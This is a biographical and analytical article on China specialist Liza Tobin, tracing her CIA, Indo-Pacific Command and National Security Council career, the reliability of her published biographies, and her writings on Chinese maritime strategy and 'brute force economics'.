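# Liza Tobin: career and work as a China analyst

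## Education and career in the published biographies

Liza Tobin is an American specialist on China. She has worked as an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), as an adviser to the US military command for Asia and the Pacific, and as a White House official under Presidents Trump and Biden. She left government in 2021 and is now managing director of Garnaut Global, which advises clients on geopolitical risk. Most of her work concerns the Chinese economy and how the Chinese state uses it.

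In the US debate about China and technology, Tobin now argues publicly about the kind of policies she once helped draft. The Free Press' *Liza Tobin*, her author page at the online newspaper, lists an August 2025 article in which she and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued that ending an export ban would help China catch up in artificial intelligence. In November 2026 she joined a panel at ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), held by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The panel's subject was why the United States has shown so little appetite for a strategy to keep its advanced industries ahead of China's.

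CIA analysts work out what secret and public information shows about a foreign country, then write up or brief their findings for the president and other officials. They do not recruit spies. Employees on detail work temporarily at another agency while still employed by their home agency. US Indo-Pacific Command, headquartered in Hawaii, directs American forces across Asia and the Pacific; it was called US Pacific Command until the end of May 2018. The National Security Council (NSC) staff coordinates foreign and security policy across the departments from the White House. A director on that staff handles one country or subject under a senior director, and several people can be China directors at once.

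### Training and first jobs

Tobin earned a bachelor's degree in China studies and biblical studies from Gordon College, a Christian college in Massachusetts. She then took a master's degree in international relations at the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), the Washington graduate school of Johns Hopkins University, where she concentrated on China and on international economics. She also did graduate work at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, which Johns Hopkins and Nanjing University run jointly in Nanjing. Chinese and international students live together there, and the international students take most of their courses in Chinese.

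All of this is in *Liza Tobin*, the biography that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published when she testified in February 2025. It also mentions work and study in Nanjing, Xiamen and Nanning. She was in Nanjing for the Hopkins-Nanjing Center and in Xiamen for a job. The biography doesn't specify what she did in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, a region bordering Vietnam.

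The only dates for her education come from *Liza Tobin*, an undated résumé under her name on the résumé site Bold.pro. It puts her first degree in 2002 and her second in 2005. It omits the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, but it lists only a summer internship between May 2003 and May 2005, so her graduate study in both places probably fell in those two years.

The résumé is also the only source for the details of her first three jobs. From August 2002 to May 2003 she was a programme assistant in Xiamen, a port on the coast facing Taiwan, for an association of Christian colleges that ran a semester abroad there. She looked after American students and led groups of 12 to 15 on three-week study tours to Beijing, Shanghai, Xi'an and Quanzhou. In the summer of 2004 she was an intern in the Pentagon's Office of Industrial Policy, where she helped research and draft a report on rising Chinese demand for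 the strategic metals used in military aircraft, its effect on their price, and what that meant for American arms makers. From May 2005 to July 2006 she worked for Defense Group Inc., a contractor, finding, translating and analysing Chinese-language public documents on science, technology and defence for US government clients.

### Working from Chinese public documents

In that last job she began using a method that runs through the rest of her career. The Chinese Communist Party has to tell officials across a very large bureaucracy what it wants, and it publishes much of this guidance. An analyst collects the speeches, plans, laws and party newspapers and sorts them by authority. A party congress report counts for more than a newspaper commentary, which counts for more than one scholar's article. The analyst then compares the wording with that of earlier texts. Party language is formulaic,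 so a change in a stock phrase is probably deliberate.

Tobin (2018) compared the wording of official Chinese statements closely in *Xi’s Vision for Transforming Global Governance*. Chinese leaders had long called for their country to "actively participate" in reforming global governance, but in June 2018 Xi Jinping called for it to take an active part in leading the reform. She considered the addition of the verb "lead" a crucial step. She also compared the Chinese with the official English. The party's translators render one of Xi's slogans as "community of shared future", though a more literal translation is "community of common destiny".

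Besides wording, an analyst looks at which office gains or loses powers, as Tobin did in *Wind in the Sails* (2018) when she examined a reorganisation that moved China's coast guard from civilian to military control. The weakness of the method is that the party writes to influence readers at home and abroad. Its documents are better evidence of what it wants officials and foreigners to believe it intends than of what it will manage to do. Tobin allowed for the possibility that the party would fall short, calling the success of those maritime reforms uncertain, though she thought the intentions behind them clear.

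### CIA and Indo-Pacific Command

According to her résumé, Tobin joined the CIA in August 2006. The résumé lists her as an "economic and political analyst" there, while her biography at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), where she later worked, describes her as an economic analyst. According to the résumé, she covered East Asia and specialised in state-owned enterprises. She briefed cabinet members, military leaders and foreign partners, and wrote for the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary for the president. She continued to use public Chinese documents alongside any classified material the agency gave her.

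In November 2015 the CIA detailed her to the military command in Hawaii. The résumé is the only source for this arrangement; the official biographies list the agency and the command as two employers. She joined a unit called the China Strategic Focus Group and advised the commander on China's economic, foreign and security policies. As part of this work, she managed a $2 million-a-year programme on what the résumé calls strategic signalling, the statements and actions by which Beijing tries to convey its intentions to other governments.

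She also led a year-long project, "China: Economics, Force, and Statecraft", on the role of economic leverage in competition and conflict between the two countries. It drew on nearly $1 million of contract research and covered the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan that set market-share goals in ten strategic sectors. The résumé says the project was meant to make contingency planning more realistic. That makes some sense for a military headquarters, since a commander planning for a crisis needs to know what pressure Beijing could put on other countries without using force. The résumé is the only source for the budget figures and the account of the project.

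The posting itself is better documented, because Tobin's articles carried author notes at the time. In May 2018 she was a China specialist at US Pacific Command. In November 2018, after the command had been renamed US Indo-Pacific Command, she was on a team that provided its headquarters with assessments of China's strategy. Neither note mentions the CIA.

### Posts from 2002 to the present

According to the résumé, Tobin was a China director at the NSC from July 2019 to November 2021 and then moved directly to SCSP, a nonprofit that works on US technology competition, chiefly with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP, and Tobin was on its founding team. During those years she also had an advisory role, listed in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Liza Tobin* as advisory council member for "GTSC Development Finance".

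Tobin had moved to Garnaut Global by the time she testified in February 2025. Its founder, John Garnaut, was a China correspondent for the Australian newspaper group Fairfax and later advised Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *John Garnaut*. The firm helps fund managers understand Chinese politics. Its researchers mine public information in Chinese, according to Monash University's *John Garnaut*, and Tobin did similar work at Defense Group.

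She also has part-time affiliations with the Jamestown Foundation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation, dates from 1984 and publishes the periodical *China Brief*, according to its *About Us* page. CNAS (2025) announced on 30 April that she was joining its programme on energy, economics and security.

| Dates | Post | Source |
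|---|---|---|
| Aug 2002 – May 2003 | Programme assistant, China Studies Program, Xiamen | Bold.pro only |
| May – Aug 2004 | Graduate intern, Office of Industrial Policy, US Department of Defense | Bold.pro only |
| May 2005 – July 2006 | Chinese-language analyst, Defense Group Inc. | Bold.pro only |
| From Aug 2006; end date unclear | Analyst, CIA | Post: USCC and SCSP; start date: Bold.pro |
| Nov 2015 – Dec 2018 | Adviser, US Indo-Pacific Command, on detail from the CIA | Post: USCC; dates and detail: Bold.pro |
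| July 2019 – Nov 2021 | China director, NSC | Years: The Free Press; months: Bold.pro |
| Nov 2021 – early 2025 | Senior director for economy, SCSP | Years: USCC; starting month: Bold.pro |
| Undated, while at SCSP | Advisory council member, "GTSC Development Finance" | Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy only |
| By Feb 2025 – present | Managing director, Garnaut Global | USCC; ITIF for Nov 2026 |
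| By Feb 2025 – present | Senior fellow, Jamestown Foundation | USCC and The Free Press |
| Apr 2025 – present | Adjunct senior fellow, CNAS | CNAS |

The evidence for the word "present" in the last three rows is stronger for some roles than for others. It is strongest for Garnaut Global, which the agenda of the ITIF conference on 17 November 2026 lists as her post. CNAS's own page, *Liza Tobin*, still listed her as an adjunct senior fellow in May 2026. The most recent evidence for the Jamestown fellowship is ITIF's speaker page, *Liza Tobin*, which listed all three roles in late November 2026. But the biography on that page is a stock text that ITIF may not have checked before the conference, and such pages can be out of date. Lawfare's *Liza Tobin* still listed her at SCSP in June 2026, more than a year after she left. She probably still holds all three roles in December 2026, though the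 Jamestown fellowship is the least certain.

### Reliability of the biographies and the résumé

Many organisations publish outlines of Tobin's career, and nearly all use the same text. The USCC, ITIF and CNAS pages, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Liza Tobin* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Liza Tobin* all include the remark that she "bridges policy, academic, and private sector perspectives". The CNAS and ITIF pages both omit the "a" before "New" in CNAS's full name. The centre's own staff are unlikely to have made that mistake, so the wording most likely came from Tobin or her firm. An older text from her SCSP years circulated in the same way, and the Global Taiwan Institute's *Liza Tobin* is nearly a copy of it.

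Five or eight matching pages are therefore little better evidence than one. This doesn't make their content suspect, since speakers commonly supply their own biographies and a false claim to have served at the White House would be easy to expose. But a page's value as evidence depends on which post it describes. CNAS has first-hand knowledge of Tobin's 2025 appointment there, and SCSP of her employment there, but neither had any particular reason to check what she did at the CIA in 2010.

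The résumé appears to date from about late 2024, since it lists 22 years of professional experience, counted from August 2002, and gives SCSP as her current employer. It looks unfinished, with one line of the SCSP entry containing only the word "Expo". Its dates are nevertheless consistent with other evidence where any exists. The author's note of November 2018 lists twelve years as a China specialist for the government, which suggests a start in 2006, and The Free Press places her at the NSC from 2019 to 2021. Tobin was probably the source for both of these too, but the note is about six years older than the résumé, so a false chronology would have had to stay consistent for that long.

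The CIA entry is the only one that must be wrong as written. The résumé marks the job as "Current", alongside a full-time post at a private nonprofit, while every official biography puts her government service in the past. Someone may have left the end date blank. Or the entry may reflect that an officer on detail elsewhere remains a CIA employee, in which case it should cover her years at the command, and perhaps later ones. None of the biographies says when she left the agency.

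According to the résumé, her time at Indo-Pacific Command ended in December 2018 and her NSC post began in July 2019, with no new job listed in between. If she was still on the CIA's staff, she may have returned to the agency for those six months, but that is a guess.

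## Work at the National Security Council, 2019 to 2021

When Tobin joined the NSC staff in July 2019, the United States and China were a year into a trade war. A China director on the staff influences which questions reach senior officials and how the papers frame them, then presses the departments to carry out what those officials decide. The director has little formal power, since the authority to set tariffs or move ships belongs to the president and the departments.

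### How a China director works

Most policy questions go up through a series of committees. Officials from the departments first meet at working level, usually chaired by someone from the NSC staff. They send questions they cannot settle to the Deputies Committee, which is made up of the departments' second-ranking officials and normally chaired by the deputy national security adviser. Above the Deputies Committee are a committee of cabinet members and then the president.

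Before a Deputies Committee meeting, a director asks each department for its position and drafts a paper that sets out the problem, the options and the disagreements. According to her résumé, Tobin proposed agendas, drafted discussion papers and action plans, and passed the deputies' guidance back to the departments. She coordinated more than a dozen of these policy processes, which involved large departments such as State, Defense, Treasury and Commerce, as well as the Export-Import Bank and other agencies that finance projects abroad. She also prepared briefing papers, speeches and talking points for the president and vice president in both administrations.

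The departments often want different things. A former official told Statecraft, an interview newsletter about how government works, that the Treasury was less hawkish on China than other departments because it traditionally represents financial firms that do not want limits on their investments there. Hawks were more common at the Defense Department and on the NSC staff. The same official warned against writing a paper from one point of view, because departments that disagree will not act on it. A director therefore needs wording that the Treasury can accept but that is still strong enough to be worthwhile to the Defense Department.

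### Her portfolio

According to SCSP's biography, Tobin led work on several China policies, covering economics and trade, military matters, climate and the environment, and Chinese influence outside the Indo-Pacific. At a director's level, "leading" mostly means running the process, since more senior people made the decisions. Her résumé lists topics for Deputies Committee meetings, including Chinese military expansion overseas, the Belt and Road Initiative, critical technology, disinformation, debt relief, and Chinese influence in Africa, Europe and Latin America.

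Tobin's colleague Rush Doshi, who joined the NSC staff in 2021, supported one item on that list when he spoke alongside her at a conversation for Citadel Securities' guests. In the firm's transcript, *China's Future Opportunities and Risks Ahead* (2025), he recalled that in his first week at the White House, officials were pushing back against Chinese efforts to obtain military bases in places like Argentina. He did not say which officials were involved.

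Chinese state banks had lent heavily for Belt and Road infrastructure in poor countries, and the pandemic left many borrowers struggling to repay. In 2020 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to let the poorest countries suspend payments to government lenders, and later agreed on a common framework for restructuring their debts. China was the largest government lender. If it gave less relief than the others, borrowers could use the money Western governments gave up to repay Chinese banks. The résumé doesn't specify what Tobin proposed.

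According to her résumé, Tobin identified harmful Chinese fishing practices as an urgent problem and led work on an action plan that resulted in a national security memorandum, a presidential directive to the departments. Biden signed a memorandum on illegal fishing on 27 June 2022, seven months after the departure date on her résumé. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's National Security Memorandum* (2022), officials described it as the first on the subject. They called China a leading contributor to illegal fishing worldwide, though they said the memorandum was not about any one country. Among other things, it directed departments to investigate vessels suspected of using forced labour.

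The timing fits her account, since a directive that needs many departments' agreement can easily take more than seven months. But 21 agencies already had a joint working group on illegal fishing when Biden signed the memorandum, and the officials on the call spoke anonymously. Tobin plausibly helped make the Chinese side of the problem a higher priority, though it is much harder to judge how far her action plan shaped the final memorandum.

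### The Strategic Approach of May 2020

The Trump Administration's *U.S. Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2020), a public report to Congress, is an example of what this kind of work can produce. The White House began by arguing that American policy since 1979 had largely rested on the hope that trade and contact would open up China's economy and politics. It said this policy had underestimated the Communist Party's will to limit reform, and that the party had instead exploited open trading rules and tried to reshape the international system in its favour.

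The administration also assumed that Beijing saw itself as competing with the West over ideology and did not answer American goodwill with compromises. It therefore meant to respond to China's actions and give little weight to China's promises. The administration's two objectives were to make American institutions and alliances strong enough to withstand Chinese pressure, and to compel Beijing to stop or reduce actions that harmed vital American and allied interests. It denied that it wanted to contain China's development or change the country's system of government. It would keep talking to Beijing, but only where talks could produce results.

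Most of the measures in the report were already under way, including tariffs, tighter screening of foreign investment, updated export controls, prosecutions for trade secret theft, and more than $10 billion of arms sales to Taiwan approved in 2019. The report is therefore closer to a justification of three years of policy than to a new plan. It also gives few ways to tell whether the policy was working. One is a target from the January 2020 Phase One trade deal, in which China promised to raise its imports from the United States by at least $200 billion over two years.

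That deal fits awkwardly with the rest of the report. The administration listed promises China had broken since the 1980s, then presented a new set of promises as important progress on the grounds that this agreement had an enforcement mechanism. It may also have written the report this way to satisfy both the officials who had negotiated the deal and those who distrusted it, though the text doesn't show who asked for which passage.

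The report's account of the past is open to dispute. Jake Werner, a historian of China at the Quincy Institute, debated Tobin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The China Challenge* (2024). He argued that until about 2008 China was moving, slowly and within limits, in the liberal direction that Washington wanted. In his view, weak global growth after the financial crisis then turned the two countries against each other. Tobin replied that Chinese aggression, including mass theft of intellectual property and the militarisation of the South China Sea, came before the American change of policy in 2017. Her point about timing is a good answer to anyone who blames that change for the rivalry, but a weaker one to Werner, who dates the break to 2008.

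### Who wrote the report

According to the résumé, Tobin co-authored the Strategic Approach, coordinated input from 20 departments and agencies, settled substantive disagreements and won the deputies' unanimous endorsement. Trump's *Text of a Letter to Certain Congressional Committees* (2020) transmitted the report to Congress under section 1261 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which matches her reference to a congressional mandate. In a short statement, *United States Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2020), the White House said it had compiled the report and coordinated it broadly across the executive branch.

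Neither record mentions Tobin or the number 20, and the report names no authors. No public record seems to confirm either claim independently. Her USCC biography says, more modestly, that she contributed to both presidents' China strategies, but she probably supplied that text herself.

The report's wording is slight evidence that Tobin drafted the passage on Xi's slogan. It uses the literal translation, "community of common destiny", which she had discussed in her 2018 article, rather than the party's official "shared future". But Matt Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, also reads Chinese and studies party texts, and other China specialists used the literal translation too.

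It is hard to credit any one official with such a report, because one person may write the first draft, ten offices may rewrite it, and a superior may then change the most important sentence. "Co-authored" could mean writing most of the text or merging other people's paragraphs. The drafts and the departments' comments on them would help show which. American law treats NSC papers as presidential records, which the public can request starting five years after a president leaves office. People have been able to request papers from Trump's first term since January 2026, and will be able to request Biden's from January 2030. A president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years, and classified papers may stay closed for longer. For now, Tobin's account is plausible and nothing public contradicts it, but nobody outside government can measure how much she contributed.

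### From Trump to Biden

Trump's private instructions in the spring of 2020 went further than the published report. In the Citadel Securities conversation, Tobin recalled that he usually prefers to make deals with China but sometimes swings towards "decoupling", or separating the two economies. He did so that spring, when the pandemic struck soon after he had signed the trade deal. He blamed Xi for damaging his chances of re-election and ordered Tobin, her boss and her colleagues to decouple. She said they spent the rest of his term trying to do so, until 11:59 a.m. on 20 January 2021.

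None of this appears in the Strategic Approach, which praises the trade deal and denies any wish to contain China. The order may have come too late to affect the text. Tobin was also speaking more than five years later, and she did not name the boss or the measures that followed.

Pottinger was the most senior China specialist among Tobin's colleagues. He had been a reporter in China and a US Marine, and he ran the NSC's Asia work before becoming deputy national security adviser in 2019. In that post he would normally have chaired the Deputies Committee meetings that Tobin prepared. Elnigar Iltebir, a Uighur American academic, was another China director under Trump. According to the journalist Bob Davis, Pottinger resigned on 6 January 2021, the day rioters stormed the Capitol. He and Tobin have since written articles together. In 2024 he told Tim Ferriss, in *A Strategic Deep Dive on TikTok,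 The Boiling Moat of Taiwan*, that he was running a small research company with colleagues including John Garnaut, whose firm Tobin later joined.

Tobin stayed on the NSC staff for about ten months after Biden took office. A new president replaces the staff's political appointees, but many directors are career officials on loan from other agencies and can stay. Biden's team gave nearly everyone on the staff some work on China. Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) reported that Kurt Campbell's Indo-Pacific team would be the largest regional team, and that others, such as the technology and global health teams, would also work on China.

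Laura Rosenberger became senior director for China and Taiwan, according to the Hoover Institution, which hosted her for a discussion. Tobin probably reported to her. Doshi arrived as a China director and later became deputy to Rosenberger or a successor. Jon Czin, another CIA analyst, also served Biden as a China director, according to ChinaTalk's *Party Time! Jon Czin on US-China 2025 and 2026*, though he may not have overlapped with Tobin.

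Biden kept much of the policy, including Trump's tariffs, and renewed three-way trade talks with the European Union and Japan. He also opened new consultations with Brussels on trade and technology and ordered work on the resilience of American supply chains. Climate policy changed more. The 2020 report had dismissed China's emissions pledges as vague and unenforceable, but Tobin's résumé says she worked on a strategy for a climate dialogue with Beijing, almost certainly under Biden. It also says she kept the government's attention on China during the handover, but gives no example.

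### The review of the Section 301 tariffs

Her clearest assignment under Biden was the tariff review. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. In 2018 the Trade Representative found that China pressed American companies to hand over technology, restricted the terms on which they could license it, directed purchases of American firms to obtain their technology, and supported hacking to steal trade secrets. Trump responded with tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Chinese goods.

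Biden had to decide whether to keep the tariffs on Chinese goods. American importers pay the tariffs, but removing them without a Chinese concession would have given up a source of pressure on China. Politico (2021) reported that the administration's review drew on advice from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, the Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, among others. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2022), Tai assumed that NSC officials had planted news stories to undermine a separate review of her own.

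Tai's position prevailed, and the administration announced no new Section 301 tariffs before her speech on China trade policy on 4 October 2021. The existing tariffs stayed, according to Roll Call's *Biden administration keeps tariffs as Tai lays out China trade strategy* (2021). Eight days after the speech, her office began taking comments on whether to restore expired exemptions for certain products, according to the law firm BCLP's *USTR to weigh renewing previously extended Section 301 exclusions* (2021). Tobin's résumé lists the review among the subjects of the Deputies Committee meetings she managed. Her preferred outcome is unknown.

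### How she remembers the job

In interviews, Tobin has talked more about the ideas behind the policy than about her daily work. She told the host of Audible's *China, Critical Minerals, and the National Security Threat in Your iPhone* that as a student she imagined a career in educational exchange and hoped China would become a "responsible stakeholder" in the liberal order. Her later change of mind closely resembles the one the White House described in 2020.

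In 2025 Tobin complained that Trump had cut the NSC staff down to a shell in his second term. She said that he was naturally more interested in trade and domestic politics, and that national security arguments now reached him less forcefully.

In *China's Brute Force Economics*, Tobin recalled that officials struggled to separate "fair" from "foul" in China's success. Some of it had ordinary causes, such as the release of private enterprise after decades of near-isolation, heavy investment in infrastructure, and the country's size. Some came from subsidies, closed markets and theft. Both kinds of cause may have helped the same firms. The distinction matters in papers for the deputies because a rival's good infrastructure is a reason to build better infrastructure at home, while theft is a reason to retaliate.

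Tobin and her colleagues found textbook terms such as "market failure" and "trade distortions" to be "thin soup". These terms describe how a market departs from an efficient one, but not whether a government intended the damage or broke the law to cause it. One advantage of the terms is that economists know how to measure many of the things they describe. Tobin wanted a term that also covered aggression and crime, and after leaving the White House she proposed "brute force economics".

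## Research articles on China's strategy, 2018 to 2022

In 2018, while she was at Indo-Pacific Command, Tobin published three articles in which she tried to establish what the Communist Party wants at sea and in the wider world. In the December 2022 article in which she proposed the term, she tried to explain how the party achieves its aims in industry and what Washington should do about it.

### China's plans for the sea

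Tobin (2018), in *Underway*, examined what China's leaders mean when they say the country must become a "maritime great power". She concluded that official documents both define the goal and set out how to reach it. The goal is for China to become the world's "main maritime power" by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. In *Wind in the Sails*, Tobin summarised the strategy as four areas of work, most of them not naval: ocean industries, the marine environment, the extraction of resources such as fish and minerals, and the defence of China's "rights and interests" in near and distant seas.

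Some American observers thought China had become a great maritime power well before 2049. Rear Admiral McDevitt reached that conclusion, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review *China as a Twenty First Century Naval Power* (2021), which also described the Chinese navy's presence in the Indian Ocean as still small and non-threatening.

The question in *Wind in the Sails* was what a government reorganisation of March 2018 would do for the strategy. Tobin relied mainly on the party's published plan for the reform, which she read alongside reports by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi's report to the 2017 party congress and the work of Chinese maritime scholars. Beijing made three changes:

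- It abolished a high-level group on maritime rights, which dated from 2012, when tension with the Philippines was rising, and gave the work to the party's Central Foreign Affairs Committee.
- It put the coast guard under the People's Armed Police, which answers only to the Central Military Commission.
- It broke up the civilian State Oceanic Administration and divided its remaining duties between a ministry for natural resources and one for the environment.

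She expected maritime claims to become a more explicit part of Chinese foreign policy if the reforms worked. The coast guard change might make the force easier for American officers to deal with, because it would no longer pretend to be civilian, but the force might also act more aggressively in disputed waters. An organisation chart is better evidence of who will give orders than of what those orders will be, and she thought many details of the new command were probably still unsettled.

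Most urgently, Tobin wanted American officials to challenge Chinese legal ideas before Beijing wrote them into a single "basic law of the sea", which China did not yet have. She also wanted the United States to ratify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which would have made it easier to accuse China of breaking the rules.

### The "community of common destiny"

In her third article of 2018, Tobin turned from maritime issues to the international order as a whole and asked what Xi meant by his repeated calls for a "community of common destiny for mankind". She relied mainly on two speeches he gave to the United Nations, in 2015 and 2017, and an August 2018 essay by Yang Jiechi, China's top diplomat. Yang called building the community the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work. The party had written the phrase into its constitution in October 2017. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had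 already used it in 2007 about relations with Taiwan.

Xi applied the idea to five areas, and Tobin compared his words on each with what Beijing did:

- **Politics.** Xi called for democracy between states, by which he meant equal standing whatever their form of government and less influence for Washington. He also wanted partnerships instead of alliances, and counted 90 of them by 2017. Tobin noted that Beijing readily threatened partners who displeased it, as it did Britain after a British warship sailed near disputed islands.
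- **Security.** He wanted dialogue and economic development to resolve crises, without Western military intervention.
- **Development.** He praised openness and markets. In Tobin's reading, "opening" meant that the world should adapt to China at least as much as China adapted to the world.
- **Culture.** He told the United Nations that no civilisation is superior to another. At home the party was detaining as many as a million Uighurs and demanding that every religion put loyalty to the party first.
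- **Environment.** Here his goals were closest to everyone else's, and he admitted that China's growth had done damage. Tobin thought cooperation on this could benefit both sides.

Tobin concluded that success for Beijing would mean replacing the American alliance system with a network of partnerships centred on China, and a world that regarded authoritarian government as better than electoral democracy. Xi did not say exactly this, but he called for "non-alliance" and gave America's allies no credit for keeping the peace since 1945, and she inferred the rest. Her inference about China's direction is reasonable, but it is less useful for judging pace. Tobin did not expect a sudden move against the alliances, because Chinese leaders fear disorder.

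Tobin still wanted Washington to tell Beijing that the free and open order had room for China. She also complained that Americans judged deals with Chinese firms by whether they broke a law or raised quarterly earnings, and she called for a framework that would account for the hidden harm to security. By 2022, when she offered such a framework, she had largely given up on inviting China into that order.

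### What brute force economics means

Tobin defined brute force economics as an "aggressive, evolving, and often opaque web of policies and tactics". Beijing uses it to win a dominant share of world markets in strategic sectors for its "national champions", companies that act to advance government policy. Other countries also use some of the tactics, such as subsidies and a protected home market. Other tactics are coercive or criminal, including espionage, theft of trade secrets, threats against foreign governments and forced labour. Her central claim is that the tactics form one long-term strategy and do more harm together than separately.

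Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that she had coined "brute force economics". In the original article, she thanked Erik Britton, who has written on Chinese acquisitions for Fathom Consulting, for originating "brute force" as a description of China's approach. Both statements can be true if Britton supplied "brute force" and Tobin made it into a concept.

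"Brute" stands for force, ruthlessness and scale. Tobin used "force" to mean that a foreign company competing with a national champion also competes with the Chinese state. Her example was the telecoms firm Huawei, which by her account had benefited from an estimated $75 billion in state support, a protected home market and decades of intellectual property theft. When other countries considered banning Huawei from their 5G networks, Chinese diplomats threatened them.

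Ruthlessness here means Beijing's willingness to treat trade as zero-sum. Tobin cited an estimate that Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property cost the US economy up to $600 billion a year, though that is an upper limit and the actual cost could be much lower.

The United States had often tolerated unfair practices by smaller trading partners. Scale matters because China can do the same things with the world's second-largest economy, and can shut foreigners out of a market of 1.4 billion people. In 2022, forecasters expected the Chinese app TikTok to earn nearly $6 billion from US advertising, while China blocked Meta.

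### Absolute and comparative advantage

Tobin used the textbook distinction between absolute and comparative advantage to explain why ordinary trade theory had misled Washington. Suppose an American worker can make either 10 turbines or 20 solar panels in a year, and a Chinese worker can make either 2 turbines or 10 panels. The American has an absolute advantage in both products because he can make more of either. But to make one turbine, the American gives up two panels, while the Chinese worker gives up five. The United States therefore has a comparative advantage in turbines, and China has one in panels.

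If one American moves from panels to turbines and three Chinese workers move from turbines to panels, the two countries together make 4 more turbines and 10 more panels. Both can be better off if they trade. According to Tobin, American officials followed this reasoning when they helped China join the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

She did not think the theory was wrong, but argued that Beijing pursues absolute advantage for China instead of greater total welfare for the world. She used the term more loosely than economists do, to mean that China wants to be the dominant producer in every strategic industry, regardless of what else it could have made with the money. In the example, Beijing would pay for both turbine and panel factories until the American factories closed. This would waste China's resources but leave its customers with no other suppliers.

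Tobin also quoted the writer Jonathan Pelson, who said the model only applies to trading partners with long-term, mainly cooperative relations. That goes too far, because the gains in the example come from a difference in costs and don't depend on good relations between the two workers. The simple model does leave out what happens if a supplier later refuses to sell, or if the next product needs skills that were lost with a factory. Tobin's argument is much stronger on those two points. She noted that China had several times threatened to cut off America's supply of rare earths, which are used in the F-35 fighter. On innovation, she cited Robert Atkinson of ITIF, who argued that Chinese competition shrinks the profits that foreign firms would otherwise spend on research.

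Tobin wrote that the United States had lost 3.7 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2018 because of the growing trade deficit with China. The title of the study in her footnote gives that number for American jobs in general, so the loss in manufacturing must be smaller.

### Solar panels, ships and wind turbines

Solar power is the clearest of Tobin's cases because each step is visible. American firms invented the technology and were the first to commercialise it. In 2006 Beijing made solar a priority in its 15-year plan for science and technology. Chinese manufacturers had access to foreign know-how, generous state support and favourable policies at home, and they expanded production far beyond what China needed. Prices fell, and they sold the surplus abroad so cheaply that Tobin considered it dumping. American and European companies lost sales, cut jobs and eventually closed. China's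 share of world solar cell production rose from 7 per cent in 2005 to more than 80 per cent.

Cheap Chinese solar panels benefited buyers, but Tobin argued that they also discouraged foreign firms from developing other kinds of solar technology, so there is probably less variety today. Much of the world's polysilicon, a key material for the panels, comes from Xinjiang, where the authorities use forced labour. Buyers may have to choose between expanding solar power quickly and avoiding forced labour.

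Shipbuilding was a priority in the same 2006 plan. Tobin cited an estimate of about $132 billion in state support between 2010 and 2018. China's share of the world market rose from roughly 10 per cent in 2002 to around 50 per cent in 2021. Other governments also subsidise shipyards, though on a smaller scale. Tobin also worried that the shrinking American merchant fleet might struggle to supply forces in a war.

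In Tobin's wind turbine example, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel stole turbine technology from the American firm AMSC instead of paying the agreed price. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018 for crimes that began in 2011. By then AMSC had lost almost 700 jobs, half its workforce, along with $1 billion in shareholder equity and $550 million in trade secrets. The conviction makes this her best-documented example of criminal conduct, but it doesn't show that Beijing ordered the theft. Tobin added that China's wind turbine exports grew from $2.9 billion in 2017 to $7.2 billion in 2021, but these figures cover the whole industry years after the crime and don't show how much of the growth came from stolen technology.

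### Selective disentanglement

By 2022 the United States had brought 27 WTO cases against China and won every one that reached a decision, according to Tobin, yet China's behaviour had often got worse. She therefore wanted Washington to concentrate on its own choices, then on those of its allies, and to expect little from Beijing. She called her proposal "selective disentanglement", a gradual reduction of economic ties where they most endanger security or competitiveness. It has three prongs:

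1. **Build on American strengths.** The government would spend more on research, support the use of advanced networks in factories, train more technical workers and speed up immigration for skilled people.
2. **Deny support to China's technological ambitions.** This means tighter export controls, which forbid or license the sale of specified goods abroad, closer screening of investment in both directions, and limits on Chinese access to the US market in critical industries.
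3. **Depend more on friends.** Small groups of countries would shut Chinese companies out of particular industries unless they met strict conditions, and more countries could join over time. Tobin admitted that American scepticism about trade deals would make this difficult.

Under the three tests she proposed for the second prong, Americans should not give China material support that would speed up its military modernisation, help it use technology to abuse human rights, or weaken the long-term competitiveness of high-tech industry in the United States and allied countries. She saw growing agreement on the military and human rights tests but wrote that the competitiveness test needed much stronger consensus.

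Few people in Washington will defend selling China parts for hypersonic weapons. But a test of competitiveness has no obvious limit, because almost any sale of good technology helps a competitor in some way. Blocking a sale can also hurt American competitiveness, since the firm may use its Chinese revenue to develop its next product, and China loses little if a foreign rival makes the sale instead. The test also lends support to the complaint of Chinese officials, reported by The Wall Street Journal (2022), that the United States is simply trying to thwart their country's rise. The White House had denied that aim in its 2020 Strategic Approach.

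Tobin could cite a change in official thinking to support the test. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". Weeks later the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Tobin wanted to go further and make American companies prove that sensitive transactions would not harm security or competitiveness. It would be very hard for them to prove that a sale today will do no competitive harm in ten years.

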